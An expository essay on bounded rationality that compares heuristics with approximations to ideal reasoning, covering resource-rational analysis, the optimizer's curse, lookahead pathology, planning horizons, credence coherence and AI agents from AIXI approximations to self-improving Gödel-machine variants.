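This looser standard lets designers build a single program for every deadline. The program runs the best rule for a deadline of 1 second, then the best rules for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a rival program has to answer at time *t*. The first power of two at or above *t* is less than 2*t*, so the single program finishes the rule for that deadline after 1 + 2 + 4 + … seconds, a total of less than 4*t*. If it runs on a machine four times as fast as the rival's, it therefore has an answer at least as good by time *t*.

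If an approximation takes ten times as long as a heuristic to do equally well, it is no worse by the asymptotic standard, but the delay still matters to an animal escaping a predator, which can't speed up its brain. If the approximation's running time doubles with every added hypothesis, no constant speed-up can offset that growth. Only in the second case does limited computing power give heuristics an advantage that faster machines wouldn't remove.

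### How much thinking is worth its cost?

An agent can also consider the cost of thinking one decision at a time. The value of a computation *c* is the improvement it is expected to bring, minus its cost:

$$\text{value}(c) = E[\text{utility of the act chosen after } c] - E[\text{utility of the act chosen now}] - \text{cost}(c)$$

When accidents cause the jams, a driver who sees brake lights loses 171 seconds on average by taking the wrong road. Suppose she estimates the highway time by imagining possible mornings, each of which takes her a second to imagine.

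| Imagined mornings | Average delay from choosing the wrong road | Time spent imagining | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 s | 1 s | 99 s |
| 10 | 54 s | 10 s | 64 s |
| 100 | 5 s | 100 s | 105 s |
| 1,000 | 0 s | 1,000 s | 1,000 s |

Imagining a hundred mornings instead of ten saves the driver 49 seconds on the road but takes 90 seconds longer, so she loses 41 seconds overall. (Sometimes further computation leads to a worse choice, even when it takes no time.) But a driver who took the back road whenever she saw brake lights would lose no time, because she would make the right choice without imagining any mornings.

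Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this trade-off to whole strategies. For a person with brain *B*, the best strategy is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \,\in\, H_B} \Big( E[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - E[\text{cost}(h)] \Big)$$

where *H* contains the strategies that the brain can carry out. The cost includes the time and mental effort that the person could have spent on something else. To explain how people think, a researcher first describes the problem they face and its ideal solution. She then assumes a set of mental operations with their costs, derives the best strategy, compares it with people's behaviour, and revises her assumptions if they don't match.

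Satisficing can be the best strategy by this standard. A person who wants to win at least $5 may take the second of seven gambles without looking at the rest, because all its payoffs are between $5.50 and $9.75. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain choices in which information takes time, effort or money to obtain. People can also think too much by the same standard. In experiments on judging whether more dots are moving left or right, people collect more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

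One can often make a given strategy optimal by choosing suitable assumptions about the resources it uses, just as one can by choosing suitable priors. Resource-rational analysis therefore explains people's behaviour only if there is independent evidence for those assumptions. Lieder and Griffiths present it as a method for building models, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

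### Deciding how to decide

The driver could not have used the table of imagined mornings, because calculating the delays in it requires the exact probability of a jam. If she knew that probability, she wouldn't need to imagine any mornings. She could instead estimate the value of thinking, but making the estimate takes time, and so does deciding how carefully to make it.

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes this regress as a series of decision problems. A person first has to decide how much to save for retirement. She could deliberate before choosing an amount, so a fuller description of her decision includes the different ways of deliberating. She could also deliberate about which of those ways to use, and so on. Each new problem includes something the previous one left out, but takes much more computation to solve. Russell and Subramanian make the same complaint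 about programs that try to choose the best possible computations for each decision, because that choice is often harder than the decision itself.

Some theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, the series of problems converges to a limit, or that further deliberation beyond some level always leads to the same act. That act then counts as rational because rational deliberation produced it. Thorstad objects that the limit is typically reached only after infinitely many steps, so it has little to do with the choices real people face.

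Thorstad also thinks that judging an answer by the policy behind it excuses plain mistakes. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. It may be rational to trust quick answers in general, because checking them all would take too long. Thorstad still wants to call this particular answer irrational, which he can't do if a rational policy makes every answer it produces rational.

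The social theorist Jon Elster suggested that the agent should stop at some level and do something satisfactory. Thorstad answers that this doesn't end the regress, because a satisficer needs an aspiration level and can deliberate about where to set it.

Thorstad's own solution is to assess each level separately. Satisficing may be the best way to book a hotel room, even if it doesn't lead to the best room, because a full comparison would take too long. A person doesn't need to solve all the levels together, because she faces only the first few, where she can make choices. She can often handle the higher ones by feel, for example by noticing that an answer seems doubtful.

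This shows which standards apply to a limited agent, but not how the agent can find a good procedure. Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis put that task outside the agent. The regress ends because the agent simply runs its program, but something still has to find that program. The mail sorter never chooses between networks, because its designers fixed the order. Lieder and Griffiths likewise propose that evolution, development and learning have already found good strategies for most of our decisions, and that people may use further heuristics to choose between strategies.

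### Finding good heuristics is hard too

Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a set of heuristics that evolution and learning have fitted to the environment. Each heuristic is easy to use, which seemed to give this theory an advantage over Bayesian theories. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2017) examined how hard it is to build the toolbox.

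*Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* (Sweers, 2015), an earlier thesis from the same group, describes the model in detail. A heuristic is a short list of cues, each with an action attached. The agent takes the action attached to the first cue that holds, or a default action if none does. A similar list selects which heuristic to use. Sweers shows that using such a toolbox is tractable, since the time needed grows at most with the square of the number of facts the agent can check.

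Building a toolbox starts with a list of situations and the satisfactory actions in each. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that picks a satisfactory action in a required share of the situations. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) counts about 56 million possible toolboxes for an environment with just five events and ten actions. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard, as the chain of 60 hypotheses showed, but Otworowska and colleagues proved that the search for a toolbox is NP-hard, whatever the required share.

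The proof translates an NP-hard problem, Dominating Set, into toolbox building. An example of Dominating Set is placing fire stations in seven towns joined by seven roads: 1–3, 1–7, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–7. There is money for three stations, and every town needs one either in the town itself or one road away. In this network, which comes from Sweers's thesis, stations in towns 2, 6 and 7 meet that requirement, and three is the fewest that can.

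Each town now becomes a situation, and each town also gets its own cue and its own action. In the situation for town 3, the cues for town 3 and its neighbours (1, 2 and 4) hold and the others don't. The satisfactory actions are those of the same four towns. A heuristic with two cues and a default has three actions, which correspond to three stations:

1. If cue 2 holds, take action 2.
2. If cue 6 holds, take action 6.
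3. Otherwise, take action 7.

This heuristic picks a satisfactory action in all seven situations, because every town has a station in it or next to it. If no three stations could cover the towns, no heuristic with three actions could succeed in every situation. A fast method for building heuristics would therefore also be a fast method for placing fire stations. Sweers adds seven dummy situations to extend the proof to toolboxes that need to succeed only half the time.

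Rich and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard even when a good toolbox is known to exist, or when there are only two possible actions. It also stays NP-hard when the environment changes gradually. If a toolbox could always adjust quickly to one new event, situation or action, one could build up any environment piece by piece, adjusting the toolbox at each step, and so solve the full problem quickly.

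Even a single heuristic can be hard to perfect. Sweers cites a 2006 proof by Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon that no polynomial-time method can find the best cue order for take-the-best, or always come close to it. This matters less than it seems, because the proof concerns the order that best fits known cases. On the German cities, simply ordering the cues by validity predicted new cases better than the best-fitting order did.

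### What evolution and training can find

The 2020 paper by Rich and colleagues extends the result to minds made of specialised modules and to resource-rational minds. Evolving any of these is intractable in general. An agent that maximises expected utility is easy to evolve, because it needs only one short program that tries every combination of actions and picks the best, but that program can take an astronomically long time to run. In a hard environment, either the agent must do the computation at each decision or evolution must do it beforehand.

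Rich and colleagues argue that proofs about the limits of algorithms apply to evolution, even though it is a random search without a goal, because random search can't do more than tractable computation can. The same limits would apply to learning, culture, or the training of a neural network.

But these are worst-case results, so they have the same limits as the results about Bayesian inference. They show that no process can reliably produce good heuristics in every environment that has them, but evolution only had to produce them in ours. Sweers also found restrictions on the environment that make a toolbox tractable to build. Worst-case hardness can matter little in practice. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-unit neural network to fit its data is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of parameters.

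Defenders of heuristics can therefore say that the world's structure makes good rules easy to find, but a Bayesian can say the same about good approximations. Rich and colleagues also suspect that the world is "friendly" in some such way, though they admit that this isn't yet an explanation. Their tentative guess is that evolution did only part of the work of finding good strategies and left minds able to put together their own as needed.

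When an agent will face many similar decisions, limited computing power favours searching for a decision method in advance, because one search can serve all of them. The search can produce a heuristic, like the fixed list of rules the mail sorter's designers ended up with, or an approximation, like the approximation to Bayes' rule that TabPFN's training produced.

Work done in advance can also lose its value when the environment changes. Suppose the roadworks end and accidents become the main cause of jams. The driver who takes yesterday's fastest road then loses two minutes a morning compared with one who calculates, and has to find a new rule. A driver who calculated correctly during the roadworks would only need to put new probabilities into the same formula once she noticed the change.

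## Can moving closer to the ideal make an agent perform worse?

The driver who calculated during the roadworks applied Bayes' rule correctly but did worse than a rule of thumb because her model was wrong. A designer who can't build an ideal reasoner may try to give an agent as many of the ideal's features as possible, such as accurate probabilities, a comparison of every option and a long look ahead. Each feature helps an agent that has all the others but can harm one that is missing some of them.

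### The general theory of second best

*The General Theory of Second Best*, by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster (1956), shows that when one condition for an optimum can't be met, the best available choice generally breaks other conditions too. Meeting as many of them as possible may therefore do harm. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares this to baking. A cook who has no chocolate should buy a cake or make something else rather than follow the rest of a chocolate cake recipe.

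Lancaster illustrated this with an economy of three sectors. The first is competitive, a monopolist controls the second and charges a high price that nobody can change, and a regulator sets the price in the third. In an ideal economy, every price would equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. But given the monopoly, the best regulated price is generally above marginal cost. If the products are substitutes, for example, people already buy too little from the monopolist, and a low regulated price would draw more of them away.

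The same thing can happen within a single decision. Suppose the driver sees brake lights and makes two mistakes. She puts the chance of a jam at 55% instead of 43%, and she thinks a jammed highway takes 40 minutes instead of 50. She therefore expects the highway to take 31 minutes and correctly chooses the 30-minute back road. If she corrects only the probability, she expects 28.6 minutes and takes the highway, which takes an average of 2.9 minutes longer than the back road.

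A simple formula shows when this can happen. Let *x* and *y* be an agent's errors in two respects, and let *c*, between −1 and 1, measure how they interact:

$$L = x^2 + y^2 + 2cxy$$

The loss *L* is zero if the agent makes neither error. But if the first error, *x*, is stuck at 1, the best value of the second, *y*, is −*c*. With *c* = 0.8, the loss is 0.36 at *y* = −0.8 and rises to 1 if the agent removes the second error completely (*y* = 0). Removing it is best only if *c* = 0, when the errors don't interact.

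*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2020) shows that the theorem's mathematics also applies outside economics. The theorem implies that one can't assume partial improvements help without knowing how the parts interact, but not that such improvements usually fail.

### Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

An agent with only rough estimates of expected utilities can imitate an ideal reasoner by picking the option with the highest estimate, but that estimate is likely to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006.

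Suppose an agent has ten options that are all worth 0, but it doesn't know this and estimates each value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. It also has an eleventh option that it knows is worth 0.5. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimated value, it takes the known option only when all ten errors are below 0.5. Each error has a 69% chance of being below 0.5, so the chance for all ten is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5%. The agent therefore picks a worthless option about 97.5% of the time and earns about 0.01 on average. An agent that always takes the known option earns 0.5.

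The maximiser does worse the more options it examines:

| Noisy options | Chance of picking one | Average payoff it expects | Average payoff it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 97.5% | 1.54 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100% | 2.51 | 0.00 |

Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing an option because its estimate is high introduces bias. An agent that fixed its choice in advance would have an expected disappointment of zero, as Ben-Haim (2019) notes in *Optimizer's Curse*.

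An agent can choose well and still be disappointed. Smith and Winkler considered three options with equally reliable estimates. If all three are worth 0, the highest estimate averages 0.85. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of an earlier figure of 0.22. In that second case, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. It expects too much, but the option with the highest estimate is still its best guess. The optimizer's curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are more reliable than others, as when one value is known exactly.

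Smith and Winkler's remedy, which Muehlhauser (2011) describes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to put a prior on the true values and compare the resulting Bayesian estimates. As in the drug example, this shrinks the noisy estimates, but it leaves the known value alone. Suppose the true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct adjustment then divides each noisy estimate by five, so an option needs a raw estimate above 2.5 to beat the known one. These are the average payoffs with ten noisy options:

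| Standard deviation of true values | Highest raw estimate | Known option | Highest adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

With the correct prior, the agent does at least as well as either simpler method in every row. The heuristic is nearly optimal when the options hardly differ, but earns less than half as much as the other methods when the options differ a lot. A wrong prior helps much less. If the agent assumes a standard deviation of 1 when every noisy option is worth 0, it only halves its estimates, so it still picks a worthless option 82% of the time and earns 0.09 on average.

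The agent can try to learn the right prior from the estimates. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis does this, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar paper a year later. The variance of the estimates should equal the variance of the true values plus 1 for the errors, so a variance close to 1 suggests that the options hardly differ. But ten estimates don't measure a variance precisely, so an agent could easily infer a standard deviation of 0.7 for the true values when they are all the same.

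### Searching deeper and choosing worse

Many game programs use minimax search, which follows the possible sequences of moves to a certain depth and scores the positions it reaches with a rough evaluation. It then works backwards, assuming that the program will choose the highest score on its own turns and the opponent will choose the lowest. In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology.

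Suppose a player has one winning move and one losing move. A program labels positions as wins or losses and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If it labels the position directly after each move and tosses a coin when the labels match, it picks the winning move 90% of the time.

Suppose the program now looks one step further, to the opponent's two possible replies to each move. Both replies to the winning move leave the player winning, but one reply to the losing move refutes it. The program recognises the winning move only if it labels both later positions correctly, which happens 81% of the time. It mistakes the losing move for a winning one 9% of the time. As a result, it now picks the winning move only 86% of the time. If each move has ten replies, and still only one refutes the losing move, the figure drops to about 65%.

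When the program works backwards, it takes the lowest of several noisy scores, so it tends to select errors, much as the maximiser did. Looking further ahead helps if later positions are sufficiently easier to judge. With two replies, the error rate in judging positions has to fall from 10% to about 7% before the extra step helps.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found that pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, is strongest when players have many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation gives only a few distinct scores. They found that it isn't widespread in real games, although it can occur in parts of chess and in some versions of the board game Kalah. Deeper search was a key reason for the success of Deep Blue,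 the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, has the same problem. This method adds one position at a time to its search tree. In the most common version, UCT, the program works down the tree by choosing the move *i* with the highest value of

$$\bar Q_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

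Here *Q̄* is the average score so far after that move, *n* is the number of visits to the current position, and *nᵢ* is the number of times the search has tried the move. A higher *c* makes the search spend more time on moves it has rarely tried. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best average.

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT on a family of games they invented, in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has a move that keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. For each setting, they used 500 games to compare UCT's accuracy after 10 search steps with its accuracy after up to 100,000. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually reduced accuracy whatever the other settings were. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves and with searches that explored widely.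 At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that, at a critical rate of 1 and with a large enough *c*, UCT gets worse with more search even if it scores every position perfectly. The reason is that the positions below a winning move and a losing move become increasingly similar. With two moves per position, these are the shares of positions in which the player is winning:

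| Steps after the move | Winning move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 69% | 66% |

The gap halves with each step. UCT averages the scores it finds, so a wide search mixes the informative early positions with many more uninformative later ones. For a search of 100 positions, the proof requires *c* to be at least about 330, but pathology appeared at much lower values in the experiments.

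Using a strong chess program, Nguyen and Ramanujan found that 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9. This doesn't show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, and they leave open whether it does in any real application. They advise users to plot accuracy against search effort before relying on UCT.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

In the chess and Go examples, the program knows the rules, but an agent in the real world often has to estimate from experience how likely each outcome of its actions is. A common approach is to plan as if these estimates were exact. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies how far ahead such an agent should look.

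In their problems, the agent moves between states, and its action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor γ sets the horizon, since a reward *k* steps away counts for γᵏ of its value. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value, but with γ = 0.6 it keeps only 0.6%. The problem comes with a true discount factor, γ_eval, but the agent may plan with a lower one. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

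$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here *R*_max is the largest reward, *n* is the number of observations of each action in each state, and |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which disappears when γ reaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate.

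The remaining symbol, |Π_γ|, is the number of policies that could be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities. If γ is 0, there is normally only one, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. If γ is close to 1, almost any policy could be optimal, including at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when there are 10 states and 2 actions. An agent with a long horizon therefore has the same problem as the optimiser, because it compares many policies using noisy estimates and picks the one that looks best.

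Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99 and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average never exceeded about 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly three steps, compared with a hundred for the true discount factor. They also tested UCT on a problem where the model was accurate but too large to search fully. An intermediate search depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of sampled sequences allowed.

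The agent can choose its horizon by testing plans on data it has set aside. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, this did almost as well as the best fixed discount factor at every sample size. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a more flexible method that learns how quickly the model's errors accumulate around each state and shortens the horizon where they accumulate fastest.

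These methods compensate for the agent's mistake of treating an estimated model as exact. An ideal reasoner would average over all the models that might be true, and planning over the true horizon would then be optimal by its own probabilities. An agent that plans with a single estimated model already departs from this ideal, so it often does better if it departs further by planning over a shorter horizon.

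### Does becoming more coherent help?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about beliefs. Ideal beliefs are coherent, which means they obey the laws of probability. People's beliefs don't, so the question is whether less incoherent beliefs are better.

The answer depends partly on how we measure incoherence. Staffel's *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015) compares several measures. Some use the distance from the agent's credences (degrees of belief) to the nearest coherent set. Others use the guaranteed loss a bookmaker could inflict on the agent.

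Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will stay dry. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1. We can score her inaccuracy by taking the difference between each credence and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), squaring it, and adding the two results. Lower scores are better:

| Credence in rain, dry | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
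| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The second row is the coherent pair nearest to her original credences, and it is more accurate whatever the weather. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel generalises this result by showing that incoherent credences can always move towards coherence in some way that guarantees greater accuracy and a smaller loss to the bookmaker. Konek accepts the strategy but thinks it needs a small change.

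The guarantee applies only to some ways of becoming coherent. The credences in the third row are also coherent, but they are less accurate than the original ones if the day stays dry. A more coherent person can also be less accurate than a less coherent one. On a dry day, coherent credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in dry weather score 1.62, while incoherent credences of 0.4 and 0.7 score 0.25. Babic objects that judgments about which of two incoherent agents is more rational depend too much on luck.

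In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, Thorstad (2021) argues that limited agents systematically have to choose between ways of thinking that promote coherence and ways that promote accuracy. A shopper with a basket of 20 items shows how the two can conflict. She estimates today's total from her usual bill, with a typical error of 5 dollars. She also guesses the price of each item, with an independent error of about 2 dollars. Her guesses probably won't add up to her estimate of the total. She could make her beliefs coherent by replacing that estimate with the sum of her guesses, but this would raise the typical error in the total to about 9 dollars.

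There is a better repair, as Staffel's result would suggest. The shopper could take a weighted average of the two totals and adjust all 20 prices to match it, which would reduce the error in the total to about 4.4 dollars. But this takes much more work for an improvement of 60 cents, and in larger problems finding such a repair may be intractable. The more accurate repair may therefore not be worth the effort, even though the easy way to become coherent makes the shopper less accurate.

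In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad distinguishes two ways of using an ideal. One, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Pasnau, is to describe the most perfect state people could reach and ask how much of it we can expect from them in ordinary life. The other is to set a standard, such as accuracy, and ask which of the methods available to an agent meets it best. The theory of second best is a problem for the first approach if it leads people to copy as many features of the perfect state as they can, but not for the second, which involves comparing whole methods by their results.

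### Heuristics as local maxima

Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, takes the second approach. He argues that people must choose between heuristics and ideal rules that they apply badly, because ideal reasoning isn't available to them. When the heuristics are more accurate, a well-informed adviser would recommend them. Karlan calls this a local rational maximum, meaning the best option within the agent's reach, even though ideal reasoning would be better.

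Karlan uses the theory of second best to explain why good heuristics can look nothing like ideal rules. He accepts that these heuristics are less reliable outside familiar environments, whereas valid deduction leads from true premises to true conclusions in any environment.

The evidence only partly supports this picture. If a heuristic were a local maximum, every small step towards the ideal would make the agent less accurate. But in Parpart and colleagues' tests on 20 datasets, a method somewhere between tallying and regression always beat tallying. Tallying was therefore not a local maximum for a computer that can carry out the calculation. It might still be one for a person who would make mistakes in the calculation, which is the case Karlan has in mind.

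### What counts as an approximation?

Karlan says that heuristics approximate the outcomes of ideal reasoning but not its method. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (Levy, 2023) examines the reverse case, in which a method resembles ideal reasoning but its results may not be close to the ideal.

Levy's example is how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. Some psychologists propose that people run a rough physical simulation in their heads several times and estimate the probability from the results. One study estimated that people's performance was consistent with three to seven runs. Levy suggests that we normally call a method an approximation if someone deliberately accepts a less than perfect answer to save effort, or if the method is known to come close to the right answer under stated conditions. A person who unconsciously runs a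 handful of simulations meets neither condition, whereas a physicist who runs thousands meets both.

People in such experiments also commit the conjunction fallacy. They may judge the tower more likely to fall with the red bricks landing in front of the blue ones than to fall at all. Levy concludes that a model based on approximate Bayesian inference can describe human thinking well without showing that people are close to rational.

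Sampling is derived from the ideal calculation and converges on the right answer, but convergence doesn't guarantee good decisions from small samples. When the driver sees brake lights and imagines a single morning, she takes the wrong road 57% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Imagining two mornings reduces this to 33%, but imagining four raises it to 43%, because one jam in four, unlike one in two, isn't enough to make the highway look slower than the back road.

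Close estimates of every option's value do guarantee a good choice. If each estimate is within ε of the true value, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the agent can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. Jiang and colleagues use the same reasoning for policies in their proof.

The guarantee requires the estimates to be close for all the options at once. In the example with ten worthless options, the errors averaged zero, but the largest was typically about 1.5. If the agent measured each option 100 times instead of once and averaged the results, the standard deviation of the errors would fall to 0.1. The maximiser would then take the known option almost every time.

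## Which approach has worked better in building AI systems?

An agent whose estimates are all close to the truth can safely pick the option with the highest estimate. Designers of AI systems rarely know in advance whether they can get estimates that good. In several fields, researchers have built both systems derived from an ideal and systems that aren't for the same job, so we can compare the results.

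### General agents

In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues presented the first approximation of AIXI that a computer can run. Their longer paper, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009, published in a journal in 2011), explains how they replaced the two parts of AIXI that make it impossible to run.

The agent considers only prediction suffix trees instead of all computable environments. These trees predict the next bit of experience from the last few bits. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and the prior favours the smaller ones. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian average over all the trees, in time that grows in proportion to how far back they look. The agent then samples possible futures from this average with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, rather than looking ahead completely as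 AIXI does.

This is a principled approximation. If the rules of the environment never change and depend only on a limited stretch of recent history, the agent's predictions converge on the correct ones. If the agent can also recover from any mistake, its average reward should approach the best possible, though by the paper's own account the argument for this isn't completely rigorous.

The approximation of AIXI still needs a heuristic for exploration. AIXI itself explores whenever doing so increases the total reward it expects over the rest of its lifetime. The approximation plans only a few steps ahead, so it misses most of the later benefits of exploring. Its designers therefore made it occasionally try actions other than the one it rates best.

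They tested it on nine small problems, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game and a reduced version of Pac-Man. In one, a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind another. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and finding the gold gains 10. Listening loses 1 point and gives a report of the tiger's location that is right 85% of the time. The agent has to discover from its own rewards that opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, while opening one after two matching reports gains 6.7.

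Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, soon handled much larger problems. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. Two of those colleagues, Joel Veness and David Silver, had earlier worked on the AIXI approximation.

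DQN has no hypotheses about how a game works. Its network estimates a value *Q* for each action *a* in each situation *s*, which stands for the total future reward. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

DQN trains its network to predict the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as estimated by the network itself. With a table of values instead of a network, this procedure provably converges on the optimal values in small problems. The proof doesn't hold for a network, and the designers needed extra techniques to keep the learning stable. The formula also takes the highest of several noisy estimates, so DQN tends to overestimate values, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues reduced this problem in 2015 by using one network to choose the next action and another to estimate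 its value, which raised scores on several games.

The Atari games and the nine small problems are too different to compare directly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Its agent, AIQI, has no world model, which is an internal representation that predicts how the environment responds to actions. AIQI predicts its future reward from its history and next action by averaging many possible predictors, weighted by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except when it occasionally acts at random.

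Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can be set up to eventually perform within any chosen margin of the best possible in every environment it allows for. The proof requires that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct prediction of its own rewards, and it gives no limit on how long the agent will take. In tests on three of the small problems, a computable version of AIQI earned more than the AIXI approximation in the same limited computing time. The AIXI approximation can perform optimally on these problems, but only with orders of magnitude more computation.

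A world model still helps an agent that learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose a task gives 1 point for pressing the left button ten times in a row, 0 for starting with the left button and then pressing another, and 0.2 for starting with any other button. A clumsy demonstrator who starts with the left button completes the sequence only 10% of the time. AIQI learns that starting left yields 0.1 points on average, so it starts with another button to get 0.2. An agent with a model of the task would predict that it could complete the sequence itself and get 1 point. Kim and Lee use a similar example to prove that AIQI lacks a guarantee that AIXI has.

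*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes a related objection to reinforcement learning without a world model. Standard methods repeat what worked in the past, which is a mistake when other agents are also learning and will behave differently. In theory, AIQI avoids this mistake because it uses Bayesian inference to predict its rewards, and its predictions can depend on the whole history. The proof therefore shows that an optimal agent can do without a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent can do without approximating ideal reasoning.

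### Programs that rewrite themselves

A program that can edit its own code needs some way to decide which changes to keep. EURISKO, an early self-modifying program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, stored its heuristics as code that it could rewrite and test, but it relied on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

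In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that relies on proof instead of the user's judgment to decide when to rewrite its own code. While working on its task, it searches for a proof that a rewrite would increase its expected utility, and makes the change only when it finds one. The proof must also show that making the change now is better than searching further. *Goedel Machines* therefore calls such rewrites globally optimal, within the limits of what can be proved.

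Such proofs are impossible to find in practice without restrictive assumptions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs code. The tool might help the model or confuse it, and nobody can deduce which from the code alone. Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each change:

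1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. Have it study its own test results and propose an improvement.
3. Have it edit its own code to make that improvement.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed the same, and the gains came from changes such as more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task. Versions of the system that always built on the latest agent, or that used the original agent to make every change, did worse. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

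Testing an agent on programming tasks measures how good it is now, but the Gödel machine cares about where a change will eventually lead. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge an agent by its whole family:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests, but its descendants pass only 4 of 20. Agent B passes 4 of 10, and its descendants pass 13 of 20. The Darwin machine would favour A because A's own score is higher, at 60%. The Huxley machine is more likely to modify B because it uses the family score, which includes the descendants' tests and is 33% for A and 57% for B. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the family score correlated with an agent's long-term potential at 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks. The measures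 that two earlier systems used had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44.

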